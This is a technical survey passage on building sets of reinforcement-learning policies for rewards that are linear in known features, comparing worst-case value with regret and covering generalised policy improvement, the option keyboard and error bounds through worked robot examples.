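| Average value over test rewards | Worst-case training | The two simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
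| 0.07 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 7 and 9 |

Each policy takes a million steps, so reaching 0.1 with four policies saves three to five million steps, even though the differences in value look small. Part of the advantage may come from the test rewards, which include negative weights. Under worst-case training, policies learn to avoid items from the second policy onwards, while training on one feature at a time never uses a negative weight. The experiment supports worst-case training as a way to choose the first few policies, but it doesn't show that the final set has low regret.

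### Why the policies look different from one another

The policies in the grid world behaved in visibly different ways. One visited only empty cells, and another went mainly for two of the item types. Zahavy and colleagues also tested the method on six simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of movement tasks. They ignored the tasks' own rewards and used the observed positions and velocities as features, which gave from 3 features for a pendulum to 24 for a two-legged walker. They trained each policy for two million steps and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

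The worst-case value rose as the method added policies, even though positions and velocities can be negative and the theorem's assumption may not hold. The policies for the cheetah, hopper and walker bodies included several ways of moving as well as static poses, some of which the paper compares to yoga. The policies for the simpler bodies differed mostly in direction and speed.

The geometry partly explains this variety. Active policies all have the same value at the worst-case weights, so their totals lie on a common plane through y\*, and some weighted average of them equals y\*. With indicator features and a reachable limit, y\* is an equal division of time. A set of specialised policies can average to an equal division only if they specialise in different things. Each new policy also trains on a reward that penalises the features the current best mixture collects most.

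But the worst-case criterion does not require variety. If one policy can divide its time equally, it is optimal on its own, as D is for the robot. The worst-case reward can also stay the same from one round to the next, as it did in the robot's last two rounds. The evidence from the control suite is mostly visual and includes no comparison with other training methods. The plot of the spread in the active policies' feature totals comes from the seed with the most active policies, so it probably shows more variety than a typical run.

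### The link to apprenticeship learning

The same loop appeared earlier in apprenticeship learning, where an agent watches an expert but doesn't know which reward the expert is pursuing. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes this reward is linear in known features. If the agent's feature totals are within ε of the expert's, their values differ by at most ε under any weights of length at most 1. The agent can therefore match the expert's performance without identifying the reward.

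Their "max-margin" algorithm finds the unit-ball weights under which the expert does better than every current policy by the widest margin. It trains a policy for those weights, adds it and repeats. Writing ψ_E for the expert's totals, the margin is

max over w of min over π in Π of w · (ψ_E − ψ(π)).

If ψ_E is the zero vector, the maximum margin is minus the worst-case value of Π, and the maximising weights are the worst-case weights. Worst-case policy iteration is therefore the max-margin algorithm with an imaginary expert at the origin. The stopping rules have to differ because the agent can get as close as it likes to a real expert's totals, which are achievable, but often cannot reach the origin.

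Zahavy and colleagues discuss this problem with "no expert" but see no direct connection between the policies that the two approaches discover, because the approaches maximise different rewards. The rewards can differ for Abbeel and Ng's simpler "projection" algorithm, but their max-margin version trains on exactly the same rewards as worst-case policy iteration. Each round, the projection algorithm moves in a straight line from its current average towards the newest policy and stops at the point closest to the expert. It may therefore miss the nearest point of the full hull, and from the fourth policy onwards it can train on different rewards. Abbeel and Ng compared their two versions on a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features and found that they approached the expert at similar rates.

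Zahavy and colleagues (2019) identified the projection algorithm as an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956 and minimises a convex function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems. Here, each linear problem is ordinary planning for one reward. The standard analysis also applies to worst-case policy iteration, which improves at least as much per round because it searches the whole hull. After t rounds, the squared distance to the origin exceeds its minimum by at most 4D²/(t + 1), where D is the largest distance between two achievable vectors of feature totals. For normalised indicator features, D is at most √2, so the bound is 8/(t + 1) however many states or features there are. This bound is very loose in practice. In the grid world, three rounds were enough, but the bound after three rounds is 2, and the squared distance can never exceed 1.

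The projection algorithm can be slow because adding a new policy shrinks the weights of all earlier ones in the same proportion, so an unhelpful early policy loses its weight only gradually. The 2019 paper adds "away steps", which take weight directly from such policies, so the number of rounds needed for an error of ε grows only with log(1/ε). Worst-case policy iteration avoids this problem because it recalculates every mixture weight when it solves for the nearest point.

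### Moving the origin changes the set

Suppose the building holds ten items of each colour, and the designer scores the robot by the items it leaves behind, counting each as −1. This subtracts 10 from both totals of every route. Under weights (w₁, w₂), every route loses 10w₁ + 10w₂, so the ranking of the routes and all regrets stay the same. But worst-case training returns a different set, because the feature polytope has moved relative to the origin. The next table shows the result of starting with route A under three scoring systems.

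| Subtracted from both totals | Final set | Worst-case value | Missing route | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {A, C, D} | −2.83 | B | 2.12 |
| 4 | {A, C} | 0 | B and D | 2.83 |
| 10 | {A, B, C} | −6.40 | D | 2.83 |

In the second row, the line from A to C passes through the origin. The method can stop there because the set is worth zero under the zero reward. In the third row, B is now the route nearest to the origin, so the method keeps B, which it missed under the original scoring, and leaves out D.

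A designer should therefore use worst-case value only if zero means something, such as breaking even. Otherwise the choice of policies depends partly on an arbitrary convention. An option to do nothing causes a similar problem. If the robot can stay at home and collect nothing, that policy's totals are (0, 0). Its worst-case value is zero, which is the best possible, so a set containing only that policy is optimal.

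With indicator features, allowing only weights that average zero removes the effect of the origin. Every reward still has an equivalent that meets this restriction, because the features sum to a constant. The worst-case value then becomes minus the distance from K to the equal division of time, instead of to the origin. Zahavy and colleagues tried the restriction and report that it made more policies relevant to the worst-case value and that the resulting policies concentrated more on particular items. However, the iteration counts they give as evidence seem to suggest the opposite, since the value converged after two iterations with the restriction and three without it.

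### An adversary that maximises regret

We can avoid the dependence on the origin by choosing the reward where the set has the largest regret. For the robot on the unit ball, this is the same as adding the vertex farthest from the current hull. Starting from A, we again add C and then D. B is still 2.12 away from the hull, so we add it too, which gives the set exact coverage.

When the measure is regret, a set can do far better than any single policy. The largest regret of one policy over the unit ball is the distance from its feature totals to the farthest vertex. The best single policy therefore has its feature totals at the centre of the smallest circle enclosing the polytope. For the robot, that centre is (4, 4), which it can achieve by tossing a coin to choose between A and C.

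| What the robot prepares | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Route D | −2.83 | 6.32 |
| A coin toss between A and C | −5.66 | 5.66 |
| The set {A, C} | −5.66 | 2.83 |
| The set {A, C, D} | −2.83 | 2.12 |
| The set {A, B, C, D} | −2.83 | 0 |

The second and third rows use the same two routes and have the same worst-case value, but choosing between the routes after seeing the reward halves the largest regret. The minimax argument fails for regret because the adversary maximises V(w) − w · y, which is convex in w rather than linear.

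The same convexity makes regret harder to compute. Finding the lowest value of a set is a convex problem that involves only the set's own feature totals. Finding its largest regret requires the optimal values of other rewards, and this problem can have many local maxima. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) note that Xu and Mannor proved the minimax-regret problem NP-hard even for one policy.

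Regan and Boutilier earlier developed an exact method for finding the single policy, possibly randomised, with the smallest maximum regret when the possible rewards form a polytope. The planner keeps a list of test rewards, each with its optimal value, and alternates between two steps:

1. A linear program finds the policy whose largest regret over the test rewards is smallest.
2. A search over all possible rewards finds the one where this policy has the most regret, and the planner adds it to the list.

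The process ends when the second step finds no more regret than the first step allowed for. The first step is fast. The second uses a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair, so the exact method is practical only for small problems. Dropping the yes-or-no requirement makes the second step much faster, with an average error well below 10% in the paper's tests.

They used the method to choose questions to ask a user about an unknown reward. Each question was whether the reward for some state-action pair was at least a given number. The planner chose pairs that its own policy or the adversary's visited often and whose reward was still very uncertain. In 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, it needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy. About 68% of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it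 no longer affected which policy was best.

A larger test, with 90 states and ten actions, involved allocating computing resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. The regret-based planner asked about only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs, compared with 68% for a planner that maximised worst-case value. Except at the very start, the regret-based planner also had the higher worst-case value, because its questions were more informative. These experiments compare the two criteria for choosing questions, not for preparing a policy set, but they show that planning for the worst-case reward can lead to questions about uncertainty that makes little difference to the decision.

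### Using a covering set to compute regret

Regan and Boutilier (2010) simplify the search for the largest regret by first finding all the "nondominated" policies, meaning those that are optimal for some possible reward. The adversary's comparison policy is always one of these, so the planner can replace the mixed-integer program with one small linear program per nondominated policy. In tests with three to seven states, this was roughly ten times as fast.

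The πWitness algorithm builds the list by taking each known policy and changing its action in one state at a time. For each change, it uses a linear program to search for a reward under which the changed policy would beat every known policy. If there is one, the algorithm computes an optimal policy for that reward and adds it to the list. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of nondominated policies.

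That number depended mainly on how many parameters the reward had. The table gives averages over 20 random problems with 64 states.

| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

In a separate test where rewards depended on two yes-or-no attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average only from 3.5 to 11.3.

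An incomplete list of policies can be enough if it forms an ε-coverage of the possible rewards. Restricting the adversary to such a list lowers the regret of any policy under any reward by at most ε, so a planner that uses the list underestimates the minimax regret by at most ε. Regan and Boutilier also prove that the maximum regret of the policy it chooses is within 2ε of the best possible. A limit of ε follows directly, because the policy's true maximum regret is at most ε above the planner's estimate, which is never above the true minimax regret. In problems with six reward parameters, about 300 policies brought the relative error below 2% with 128 states, and about 500 did so with 256 states.

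πWitness gives no bound on ε while it is running. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, therefore adapted Cheng's linear support algorithm, described in the previous section, to rewards. At each corner weight, the planner computes the optimal value and adds the policy for the corner with the largest actual regret. This is direct training against the regret adversary, and the largest regret at any corner is a bound on ε. It requires solving a planning problem at every new corner, which is affordable for a fast planner but not when each solution takes a long training run. In random problems with 128 states, 500 policies reduced the largest regret to under 1% of its initial value, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly 0.1%.

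Another test of the approach used a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The reward had 12 unknown parameters, including the penalties for delay and for intrusive prompts, which a caregiver would have to specify. To keep each regret calculation under a second, the planner held fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. With a fixed set of this size, the bound on regret stalled at about 18% of its initial level after 40 questions. When the planner used the ten seconds available during each question to delete policies that the answers had ruled out and add better ones, it found the optimal policy after about 60 questions.

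### Choosing between value and regret

Worst-case value is a suitable measure when the designer needs to guarantee an absolute minimum value, or when an opponent can set the reward. In either case, if randomising is acceptable, one good mixed policy makes a larger set unnecessary. Regret is the better measure when the purpose of having several policies is to use the one that fits the revealed reward.

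Regret also has a weakness, because it depends on which other policies exist. If the robot can prepare only one of its original routes, its largest regret over the unit ball is 6.32 with D and 6.71 with B, so D is better. If it then discovers a sixth route with totals (10, 6), D's largest regret rises to 8.94 and B's stays at 6.71, so B becomes the better choice although neither route has changed. The discovery does not change their worst-case values, which are −2.83 for D and −7.81 for B.

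The amount of training required may also determine which method to use when each policy takes millions of steps. A designer can find the next worst-case reward with almost no extra computation, but finding the largest regret exactly requires optimal values that only more training can supply. For a handful of varied policies, worst-case training is a reasonable start, as it was in the Four Room experiment. Once the worst-case value stops rising, the designer can keep all the policies, including the inactive ones, and continue with corner weights.

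## Can combining policies reduce the number that must be learned?

An agent that runs one stored policy throughout needs a policy for every necessary vertex of the feature polytope. An agent that can switch between policies while acting may need fewer, because a policy it hasn't stored may share some of its actions with one stored policy and the rest with another. It can switch by a fixed rule, use a controller trained in advance, or plan again once it knows the reward.

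### Generalised policy improvement

Barreto and colleagues introduced generalised policy improvement in 2016 together with successor features. In each state s, the agent computes ψ(s, a; π) · w, the value of taking action a now and following π from then on, for every action a and every stored policy π. It then takes the action with the highest value. Because the agent repeats this calculation in every state, it can change policies at any time. It may also take an action that none of its stored policies would take.

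To prove that this never does worse than the set-max policy, let M(s, a) be the largest of these products over the stored policies, and let g(s) be the action with the highest M(s, a). Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, earns an expected reward r and reaches state s′. For every stored policy π,

M(s′, g(s′)) ≥ M(s′, π(s′)) ≥ ψ(s′, π(s′); π) · w,

because g(s′) is the best action by this measure and M takes the best policy. Multiplying by γ, averaging over next states and adding r gives

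r + γ · E[M(s′, g(s′))] ≥ ψ(s, a; π) · w.

This holds for every stored policy, so the left side is at least M(s, a). We then apply the same inequality to M(s′, g(s′)), to M at the state after that, and so on. Each application replaces part of the prediction with a reward that the combined policy earns. The remaining prediction moves one step further into the future, where discounting shrinks it towards zero. The value of taking a and then following g is therefore at least M(s, a).

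From any start state, the combined policy has at least as high a value as every stored policy. Its average value over the start distribution is therefore at least as high as that of the set-max policy, which is the best stored policy on average.

Barreto and colleagues add that if no stored policy is best in both of two states, the combined policy beats each stored policy in at least one of those states. This doesn't guarantee a gain from the starting state, since the agent may never reach the state where it would benefit.

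Combining policies can greatly reduce the number that must be learned. The robot with ten stages of left and right rooms needs 1,024 policies if it must follow one from start to finish. With generalised policy improvement, it needs only "always go left". This policy visits the same later rooms whichever room the robot enters next, so the two options differ only in the weight of the next room. The robot therefore makes the best choice at every stage, whatever the weights.

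### Two policies that yield a third

That example is unusually easy because each choice earns its reward immediately. Suppose instead that a robot passes through two halls, and in each it enters either a red room or a blue room, where it can take or leave the items. In the first hall, the red room holds four red items and the blue room holds one blue item. In the second hall, the red room holds one red item and the blue room holds three blue items. We ignore discounting.

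The robot has stored a red policy, which enters red rooms and takes only red items, and a blue policy, which does the same for blue. Their (red, blue) totals are (5, 0) and (0, 4). On the simplex, exact coverage also requires a policy with totals (4, 3), which is best for red weights from 1/5 to 3/4. The next table shows how the robot judges its first move.

| First move | Policy followed afterwards | Totals | Value at red weight 0.5 | Value at red weight 0.4 |
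|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the red room | Red | (5, 0) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Enter the red room | Blue | (0, 3) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Enter the blue room | Red | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Enter the blue room | Blue | (0, 4) | 2.0 | 2.4 |

At red weight 0.5, the robot enters the red room and takes the four items. In the second hall, three blue items are worth more than one red item, so it switches to the blue policy. It ends with (4, 3), worth 3.5, although neither stored policy is worth more than 2.5.

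At red weight 0.4, the robot enters the blue room and ends with (0, 4), worth 2.4, although (4, 3) would be worth 3.4. It makes this mistake because it judges each move as if it would follow one stored policy from then on. Entering the red room is the better choice only if the robot takes the red items and then switches policies, and none of its predictions includes that switch.

Combining the two policies removes all the regret for red weights above 4/9 and none of it below. At exactly 4/9, the first moves tie, and a robot that enters the blue room has a regret of 1.22. This is also the largest regret of the set-max policy, so combining the policies lowers the average regret here but not the worst case.

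### Why three policies were enough in Deep Sea Treasure

Alegre and colleagues needed only three stored policies to reproduce all ten optimal ones in Deep Sea Treasure, probably because of its layout. A policy specifies what to do in every cell, including cells it would never reach by itself. A policy trained only to save time goes to the nearest treasure from wherever the submarine is. If the submarine first travels some way towards a distant treasure and then switches to this policy, it can reach a treasure that no stored policy reaches from the starting cell.

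The submarine still faces the robot's problem of judging the first move. If the nearest treasure is poor and the farthest takes too long, a treasure in between may be best, but the two extreme policies may not make setting out for it look worthwhile. The third policy, trained for intermediate weights, gives the submarine a middle destination to compare with the other two.

No theorem promises a similar saving elsewhere. Alegre and colleagues prove that the combined policy is optimal for every reward if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, but in that case the set-max policy is optimal too. For incomplete sets, they bound the largest regret by the smaller of two numbers. One is the set-max policy's own largest regret. The other is

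2/(1 − γ) · φ_max · D,

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector, and D is the largest distance from any weight vector to the nearest one the agent has trained on. But the earlier argument for a grid of weights gives the set-max policy this second bound as well, because two vectors of feature totals are never more than 2φ_max/(1 − γ) apart. Neither bound therefore gives any credit for switching. The example with two halls shows that a better general bound in terms of the set-max policy's largest regret is impossible, since switching leaves that regret unchanged there.

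### One policy per feature

In *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, Alver and Precup (2021) look for conditions under which d policies are enough for d features. They assume that transitions are deterministic and that the features are "independent". Each feature is either zero or a fixed positive constant, and is zero on the first step. From every start state, the agent must also be able to collect everything that counts towards one feature without collecting anything that counts towards another.

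The method trains one policy per feature to seek that feature and avoid the others. If each policy collects only its own feature, they form a set of independent policies. Alver and Precup proved that generalised policy improvement over this set earns the highest possible undiscounted total reward for every weight vector.

Alver and Precup begin their proof by stating that such a policy has successor features of zero for every feature except its own, i, so its value is wᵢ times its total for that feature. They conclude that the agent collects every feature with a positive weight and avoids those with negative weights. The zeros are correct along a policy's own route, but not after an arbitrary first action, which might move the agent onto another kind of item.

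The conclusion also requires that going for one kind of item never cuts the agent off from another. The robot in the two halls is a counterexample because it can't go back. If it picks up items one at a time, its features meet the definition of independence and its red and blue policies form an independent set, but at red weight 0.4 it earns only 2.4 out of a possible 3.4.

In Alver and Precup's main test, the agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid for 50 steps, collecting or avoiding items of two types, and can return to cells it has visited. The two independent policies did well on all 17 test rewards, and adding three more policies didn't help. Two policies that were each trained with a weight of zero on one item type did poorly when one type was harmful, because they had not learned to avoid it. The independent policies also did better than these when the agent had a 12.5% or 25% chance of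 slipping on each move, although the theorem doesn't apply to random transitions.

In the same experiment, worst-case training produced 13 different sequences of policies depending on its first reward, and only four included both independent policies. Alver and Precup did not test rewards that make both item types harmful, where a worst-case set should do best.

The guarantee fails under discounting even when the agent can reach every item, because the order of collection affects the total. Suppose γ = 0.9 and there are six kinds of item, each with weight 1. A red item lies two steps to the left, and one item of each other kind lies three to seven steps to the right. Each independent policy is valued only on its own kind of item, so the red item has the highest value, 0.9, compared with 0.81 for the nearest item on the right, and the agent goes left first. This earns a discounted total of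 3.08, while collecting the five items on the right first earns 3.52. The undiscounted total is the same because both orders collect all six items. Alver and Precup acknowledge that their measure does not distinguish fast policies from slow ones, which fits the method's poor results in the discounted Four Room test.

### The option keyboard

In generalised policy improvement, the agent uses the weights of the true reward in every state. In *The Option Keyboard*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) instead train a controller that can choose different weights as the agent moves. The agent then acts as if these were the weights of its reward, while still pursuing the original reward. The name refers to a piano keyboard, where each stored policy is a key and the weights combine keys into chords.

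The keyboard solves the two-hall problem using the same two stored policies. The controller gives all the weight to red items in the first hall and to blue items in the second, so the robot ends with (4, 3) whether the red weight is 0.4 or 0.5.

In the original version, the controller chooses weights, and the agent follows them until it selects a special action that ends the current behaviour. In one test, an agent searched for food to keep two nutrients within a healthy range. At any moment it may seek, avoid or ignore each nutrient, so m nutrients give 3ᵐ combinations. With two nutrients, two learned behaviours replaced separate behaviours for the eight combinations other than ignoring both.

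In another test, a simulated four-legged robot that had learned to walk in three directions, 120° apart, had to reach a moving target. It relied mostly on a single behaviour for directions close to one of those three, and combined the behaviours for directions in between. It learned the task faster than a method that controlled the joints directly, even counting the time spent learning to walk. Giving the controller more directions to choose from slowed learning but improved final performance.

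### Choosing policies for the keyboard

Barreto and colleagues chose the stored behaviours by hand. The Option Keyboard Basis (OKB) of Alegre and colleagues, mentioned earlier, chooses them automatically. Its controller receives the state and the true weights, and it outputs the weights to use at that step. The method works as follows:

1. Train a first policy, for example for equal weights on all features.
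2. Train the controller on the corner weights of the policies it can currently produce. Repeat this as new corner weights appear.
3. Collect the corner weights of the stored policies and of the controller's policies, and test whether the keyboard can behave optimally at each.
4. If every corner weight passes, stop. Otherwise train a policy for one that fails, store it, delete any redundant policies and return to step 2.

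The test in step 3 uses the advantage of each action, which is the value of taking that action once and then following the controller, minus the value of following the controller from the start. Computing it does not require knowing the optimal value. If an action still has a positive advantage in some state after the controller has finished training for a reward, no choice of weights can make the keyboard select that action there, because the controller would otherwise have learned to do so. If no action has a positive advantage in any state, no single change improves the policy, so it is optimal.

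The test is less reliable with learned estimates. Random errors make some advantages look positive even when the policy is optimal, and the agent checks only states and actions that it saw in training. Alegre and colleagues average the positive advantages at each corner weight and train next on the weight with the highest average. This orders training sensibly, but it cannot prove that the set is complete.

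With exact training, OKB provably behaves optimally for every reward in the family and needs no more stored policies than a convex coverage set. The loop adds a policy only for a reward that the keyboard cannot yet solve. No stored policy can be optimal for that reward, because otherwise the controller could solve it by outputting the true weights in every state. Each addition therefore supplies a new vertex, provided that training returns a vertex when policies tie, so the loop must stop by the time it has found every vertex.

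The theorem allows the two numbers to be equal. Alegre and colleagues give an example in which each reward requires going down a different corridor. The paper's statement that OKB significantly reduces the total cost therefore depends on its experiments.

These experiments compare OKB with SFOLS combined with generalised policy improvement. Both methods interacted with the environment the same number of times per iteration, and OKB used half of its interactions for the controller.

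| Environment | Features | Steps per iteration | Result for OKB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecart | 3 | 25,000 | Close to optimal with two or three stored policies |
| Highway | 3 | 100,000 | Higher average return than SFOLS |
| FetchPickAndPlace | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 50,000 | Lead over SFOLS grew with the number of features |

The growing lead in FetchPickAndPlace, the robotic-arm task, is the strongest evidence for OKB, because the number of policies in a convex coverage set tends to grow quickly with the number of features. However, all these results are averages over test rewards, so they don't show how large the regret can be. The short training runs may also have disadvantaged SFOLS, as they did in Deep Sea Treasure. GPI-LS would have been harder to beat.

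### Does the controller remove the complexity or take it over?

A small number of stored policies can be misleading, because the controller's weights don't have to represent any real preference. Suppose the robot in the two halls has stored only the blue policy. In the first hall, entering the red room and then following this policy gives (0, 3), while entering the blue room gives (0, 4). If the controller puts a negative weight on blue items, the robot enters the red room. Once inside, taking the items gives (4, 3) and leaving them gives (0, 3), so a positive weight on red items makes the robot take them. The controller can determine every other choice in the same way. One stored policy is therefore enough for this robot to carry out any plan, but only because the controller chooses each step.

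The same thing can happen in larger problems. With one stored policy, the keyboard can select an action if some weights give that action's successor features the highest weighted sum among all the actions in that state. If there are n actions and at least n − 1 features, the n vectors of successor features are normally all vertices of their convex hull, just as three points in a plane normally form a triangle. Suitable weights then exist for every action, so the controller can produce any deterministic policy from a single stored policy. In effect, choosing weights is then the same as choosing an action, and the controller still has to solve the original problem.

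FetchPickAndPlace has eight actions, so eight features are enough to reach this point in principle. In practice, the successor features of different actions may be too similar for a neural network to distinguish. The keyboard's growing range fits the earlier finding that choosing training weights carefully matters less with more features.

The controller must also produce a different behaviour for every necessary vertex, however few policies it combines. If exact coverage requires 1,000 policies, the controller must produce 1,000 different vectors of feature totals as the true weights change. So the number of stored policies is a poor measure of how much the agent has to learn.

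Still, learning when to use existing skills can be easier than learning every action from scratch. OKB did better than SFOLS with the same number of interactions, so training the controller didn't cancel out the benefit of learning fewer policies. In one drive in the Highway task, the controller's weights stayed almost constant for ten steps while the car changed lanes, accelerated and coasted. A controller that rarely changes its output has a simpler task than a policy that must choose each of those moves. OKB's advantage should be largest in environments where the same skills are useful for long stretches under many rewards.

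### Planning after the reward is known

If the dynamics are known and planning is fast, the agent doesn't need to store any policies and can solve the problem once it knows the weights. Generalised policy improvement does a little of this planning, looking one action ahead and using stored predictions for the rest. In the two-halls example with a red weight of 0.4, another round of improvement would find the best plan. The combined policy takes the items if the robot is in the first red room, so evaluating that policy gives a value of 3.4 for entering the room. But the robot can calculate this only after it knows the weights.

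Some choices can't wait for the weights. Yang's menus of first actions suit cases such as a warehouse that must reserve loading bays before it knows how customers value speed, fuel use and careful handling. As explained earlier, a menu loses nothing if its plans reach every vertex of the feature polytope. In one of Yang's examples, four bays lead to these outcomes:

| Bay | Possible totals |
|---|---|
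| a | (0, 0), (2, 0), (1, 2) |
| b | (0, 2), (2, 2) |
| c | (0, 0), (0, 2) |
| d | (2, 0), (2, 2) |

The polytope is a square with four corners, so a library of complete policies needs four members. Two bays are enough for a menu, either a and b or c and d.

A menu can be exponentially smaller than a policy library. Suppose one initial action leads to d yes-or-no choices, each controlling a separate feature, and another leads to an outcome where every feature is zero. The library needs 2ᵈ policies, but the menu needs only the action that leads to the choices, because the agent makes those choices after seeing the reward.

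Reserving every first action always works, so the problem is hard only when the menu must be small. Yang classifies the difficulty of checking whether a given menu loses nothing and of deciding whether a menu of a given size exists. The results apply to layered graphs with deterministic outcomes, where each step adds at most one unit to one feature.

| Number of features | Checking a menu | Finding a smallest menu |
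|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Fixed at 2 or more | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Part of the input | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

With one feature, the agent needs at most two first actions, one that can reach the highest total and one that can reach the lowest. With two features, Yang places the outcomes on a parabola, so that each is the only best outcome for some weights. Yang also chooses which outcomes each first action can reach, so finding the smallest set of first actions that reaches them all is the set cover problem mentioned earlier.

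When the number of features can grow, even checking whether a menu succeeds is hard. Yang uses a yes-or-no feature for each variable in a logical formula, so each assignment of true and false is a corner of a cube. One first action can reach every corner, and a second can reach only the corners that make the formula true. A menu with only the second action loses nothing exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. A single missed plan proves that a menu fails, but there is no known way to give a short proof for every menu that succeeds.

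To find the smallest menu, the planner must also ask whether some menu of a given size works for every reward. The class Σ₂ᵖ consists of questions of this form, which ask whether something exists that works in every case. Allowing a small loss doesn't make the problem easier in these constructions, because missing any outcome loses at least 1 unit of reward under some weights between −1 and 1. If the planner can list the vertices and the actions that reach them, a greedy method finds a menu at most ln v + 1 times as large as the smallest, where v is the number of vertices.

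The planner could also restrict the actions in later states. If the agent must be able to act optimally from every state, each state's menu must include an optimal action for every reward, so the planner can choose the menus separately. If the agent only needs to act optimally from the original start, the planner can remove more actions. For example, suppose the agent can reach either of two rooms, and each offers a total of 0 or 1. The planner can remove the action that earns 1 from one of the rooms, but an agent that ended up in that room by accident then couldn't earn 1.

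A menu of first actions is useful when keeping those actions available takes many resources and later planning takes little effort. A rescue team that must train responders in complete plans gains little from a menu, because a list of first actions leaves most of each plan unrehearsed.

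## What remains of the guarantee when policies, features or rewards are approximate?

The guarantees so far assume that the agent knows the exact feature totals of its policies and the exact revealed weights, and that the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features. With neural networks and real tasks, none of these assumptions holds exactly. Small errors add to the regret, and they add much more if the agent repeats the resulting mistake at every step.

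### Errors in policies and in their predicted values

A training error leaves the agent with a worse policy, but if training comes within ε of the optimum at every corner weight of the final set, the regret is at most ε for all weights, as explained earlier. A prediction error can also make the agent pick the wrong policy from a good set. If every stored policy's predicted value is within η of its true value, the chosen policy may be overrated by up to η and the best one underrated by up to η, so the choice loses at most 2η. The set-max policy's total regret is therefore at most ε + 2η.

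Generalised policy improvement makes a new choice in every state, so it can repeat the error. Barreto and colleagues prove that if the predictions for every state and action are within η of the true values, the combined policy falls short of the best stored policy by at most 2η/(1 − γ).

A loss of nearly this size is possible. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent has one state and one stored policy, which always takes action a and earns 1 per step, for a total of 100. Action b earns 0.9 and leads back to the same state, so taking b once and then following the stored policy is worth 99.9. If the agent's prediction is 0.06 too low for a and 0.06 too high for b, it prefers b. It then makes the same choice at every step and earns 90 in total, a loss of 10 where the bound is 12. Following the stored policy would have lost nothing. Combining policies can therefore do worse than the set-max policy when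 predictions are inexact, though it never does when they are exact.

Successor-feature predictions accumulate errors because each one is trained on the estimate at the next state. If each estimate violates its recursion by at most b, measured in value, its total error can reach b/(1 − γ). The bound for the combined policy is then 2b/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, this is 20,000 times b.

These bounds depend on the largest error over all states and actions, which nobody can determine from a trained neural network. A designer can get a more useful guarantee by running each stored policy from the start many times and averaging its features. Choosing the set-max policy requires only those averages, so the 2η in its guarantee then depends on sampling error rather than on the network's accuracy in rarely visited states.

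### One network instead of a list

An agent can train one network that takes the reward weights as an input instead of storing separate policies. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) combines this idea with generalised policy improvement. The network predicts ψ(s, a; z), the successor features of the policy for task z. The agent can set z to the revealed weights w, or compute ψ(s, a; z) · w for several values of z and take the action with the highest value.

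Envelope Q-learning, from *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), uses a similar comparison during training. Suppose a network for the robot with five routes has learned route B at red weight 0.6 but still predicts C's totals at even weights. An ordinary update at even weights uses only the predictions for those weights, where C is worth 4. The envelope update also uses the network's predictions for other weights, which include B. At even weights B is worth 5.5, so the update uses B for the target.

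Forward-backward representations, developed by Touati and colleagues, learn the features too. They approximate the discounted visits from each state and action to every other state as the product of two learned functions. One function supplies features for expressing rewards, and the other serves as successor features.

Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, point out that conditioning a single network on the reward takes the same time however many behaviours the network holds, while searching a list of behaviours takes longer as the list grows.

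However, the network still has to represent all the behaviours that the list would contain, and the best behaviour can change abruptly. As the red weight passes 1/3, the robot's best route jumps from C to B. A network that changes smoothly with the weights has to produce something in between near that point. Choosing between B and C at random would do little harm there, because the two routes are almost equally good. Averaging their actions could do much more harm, because if the robot steers left around a pillar on one route and right on the other, the average steers it into the pillar.

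### Exact optimisation and sampled weights

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid the jumps by changing the objective. For feature totals f and positive preferences ω that sum to one, they maximise

−τ · log Σₖ exp(ωₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ),

where Iₖ is at least the highest achievable total of feature k, and τ controls the smoothing. When τ is small, this is close to minus the largest weighted shortfall, so the agent tries to reduce whichever shortfall is worst.

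The paper proves that each ω has exactly one optimal vector of totals, and that every point on the Pareto front is optimal for some ω. If no preference falls below a fixed positive level, the optimal totals also change continuously with ω, at a limited rate. For a fixed ω, the error of the paper's exact algorithm shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k iterations. These results apply to known decision processes with finitely many states and actions, in which every state can be the start. They do not cover neural networks.

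The preferences ω differ from reward weights, so an agent that uses the revealed reward weights as ω can lose value even with exact optimisation. If the robot may randomise, Iₖ is 8 for both colours and τ is close to zero, equal preferences lead to average totals of about (5.33, 5.33). Under the linear reward with even weights, these totals are worth about 5.33, while route B is worth 5.5. Vertices are enough to cover a linear reward family, so Kubo and colleagues' criticism that linear weights find only vertices does not apply here.

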